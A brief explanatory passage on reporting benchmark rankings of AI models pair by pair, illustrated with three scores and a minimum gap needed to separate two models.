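Rankings are best reported pair by pair, showing which models the test can tell apart. If three models score 72, 71 and 70, and the test needs a gap of 1.5 points to separate two models, each model is tied with its neighbour but the first is clearly ahead of the third. Putting all three in one tier would hide that difference, and numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would imply two differences that the data do not support.
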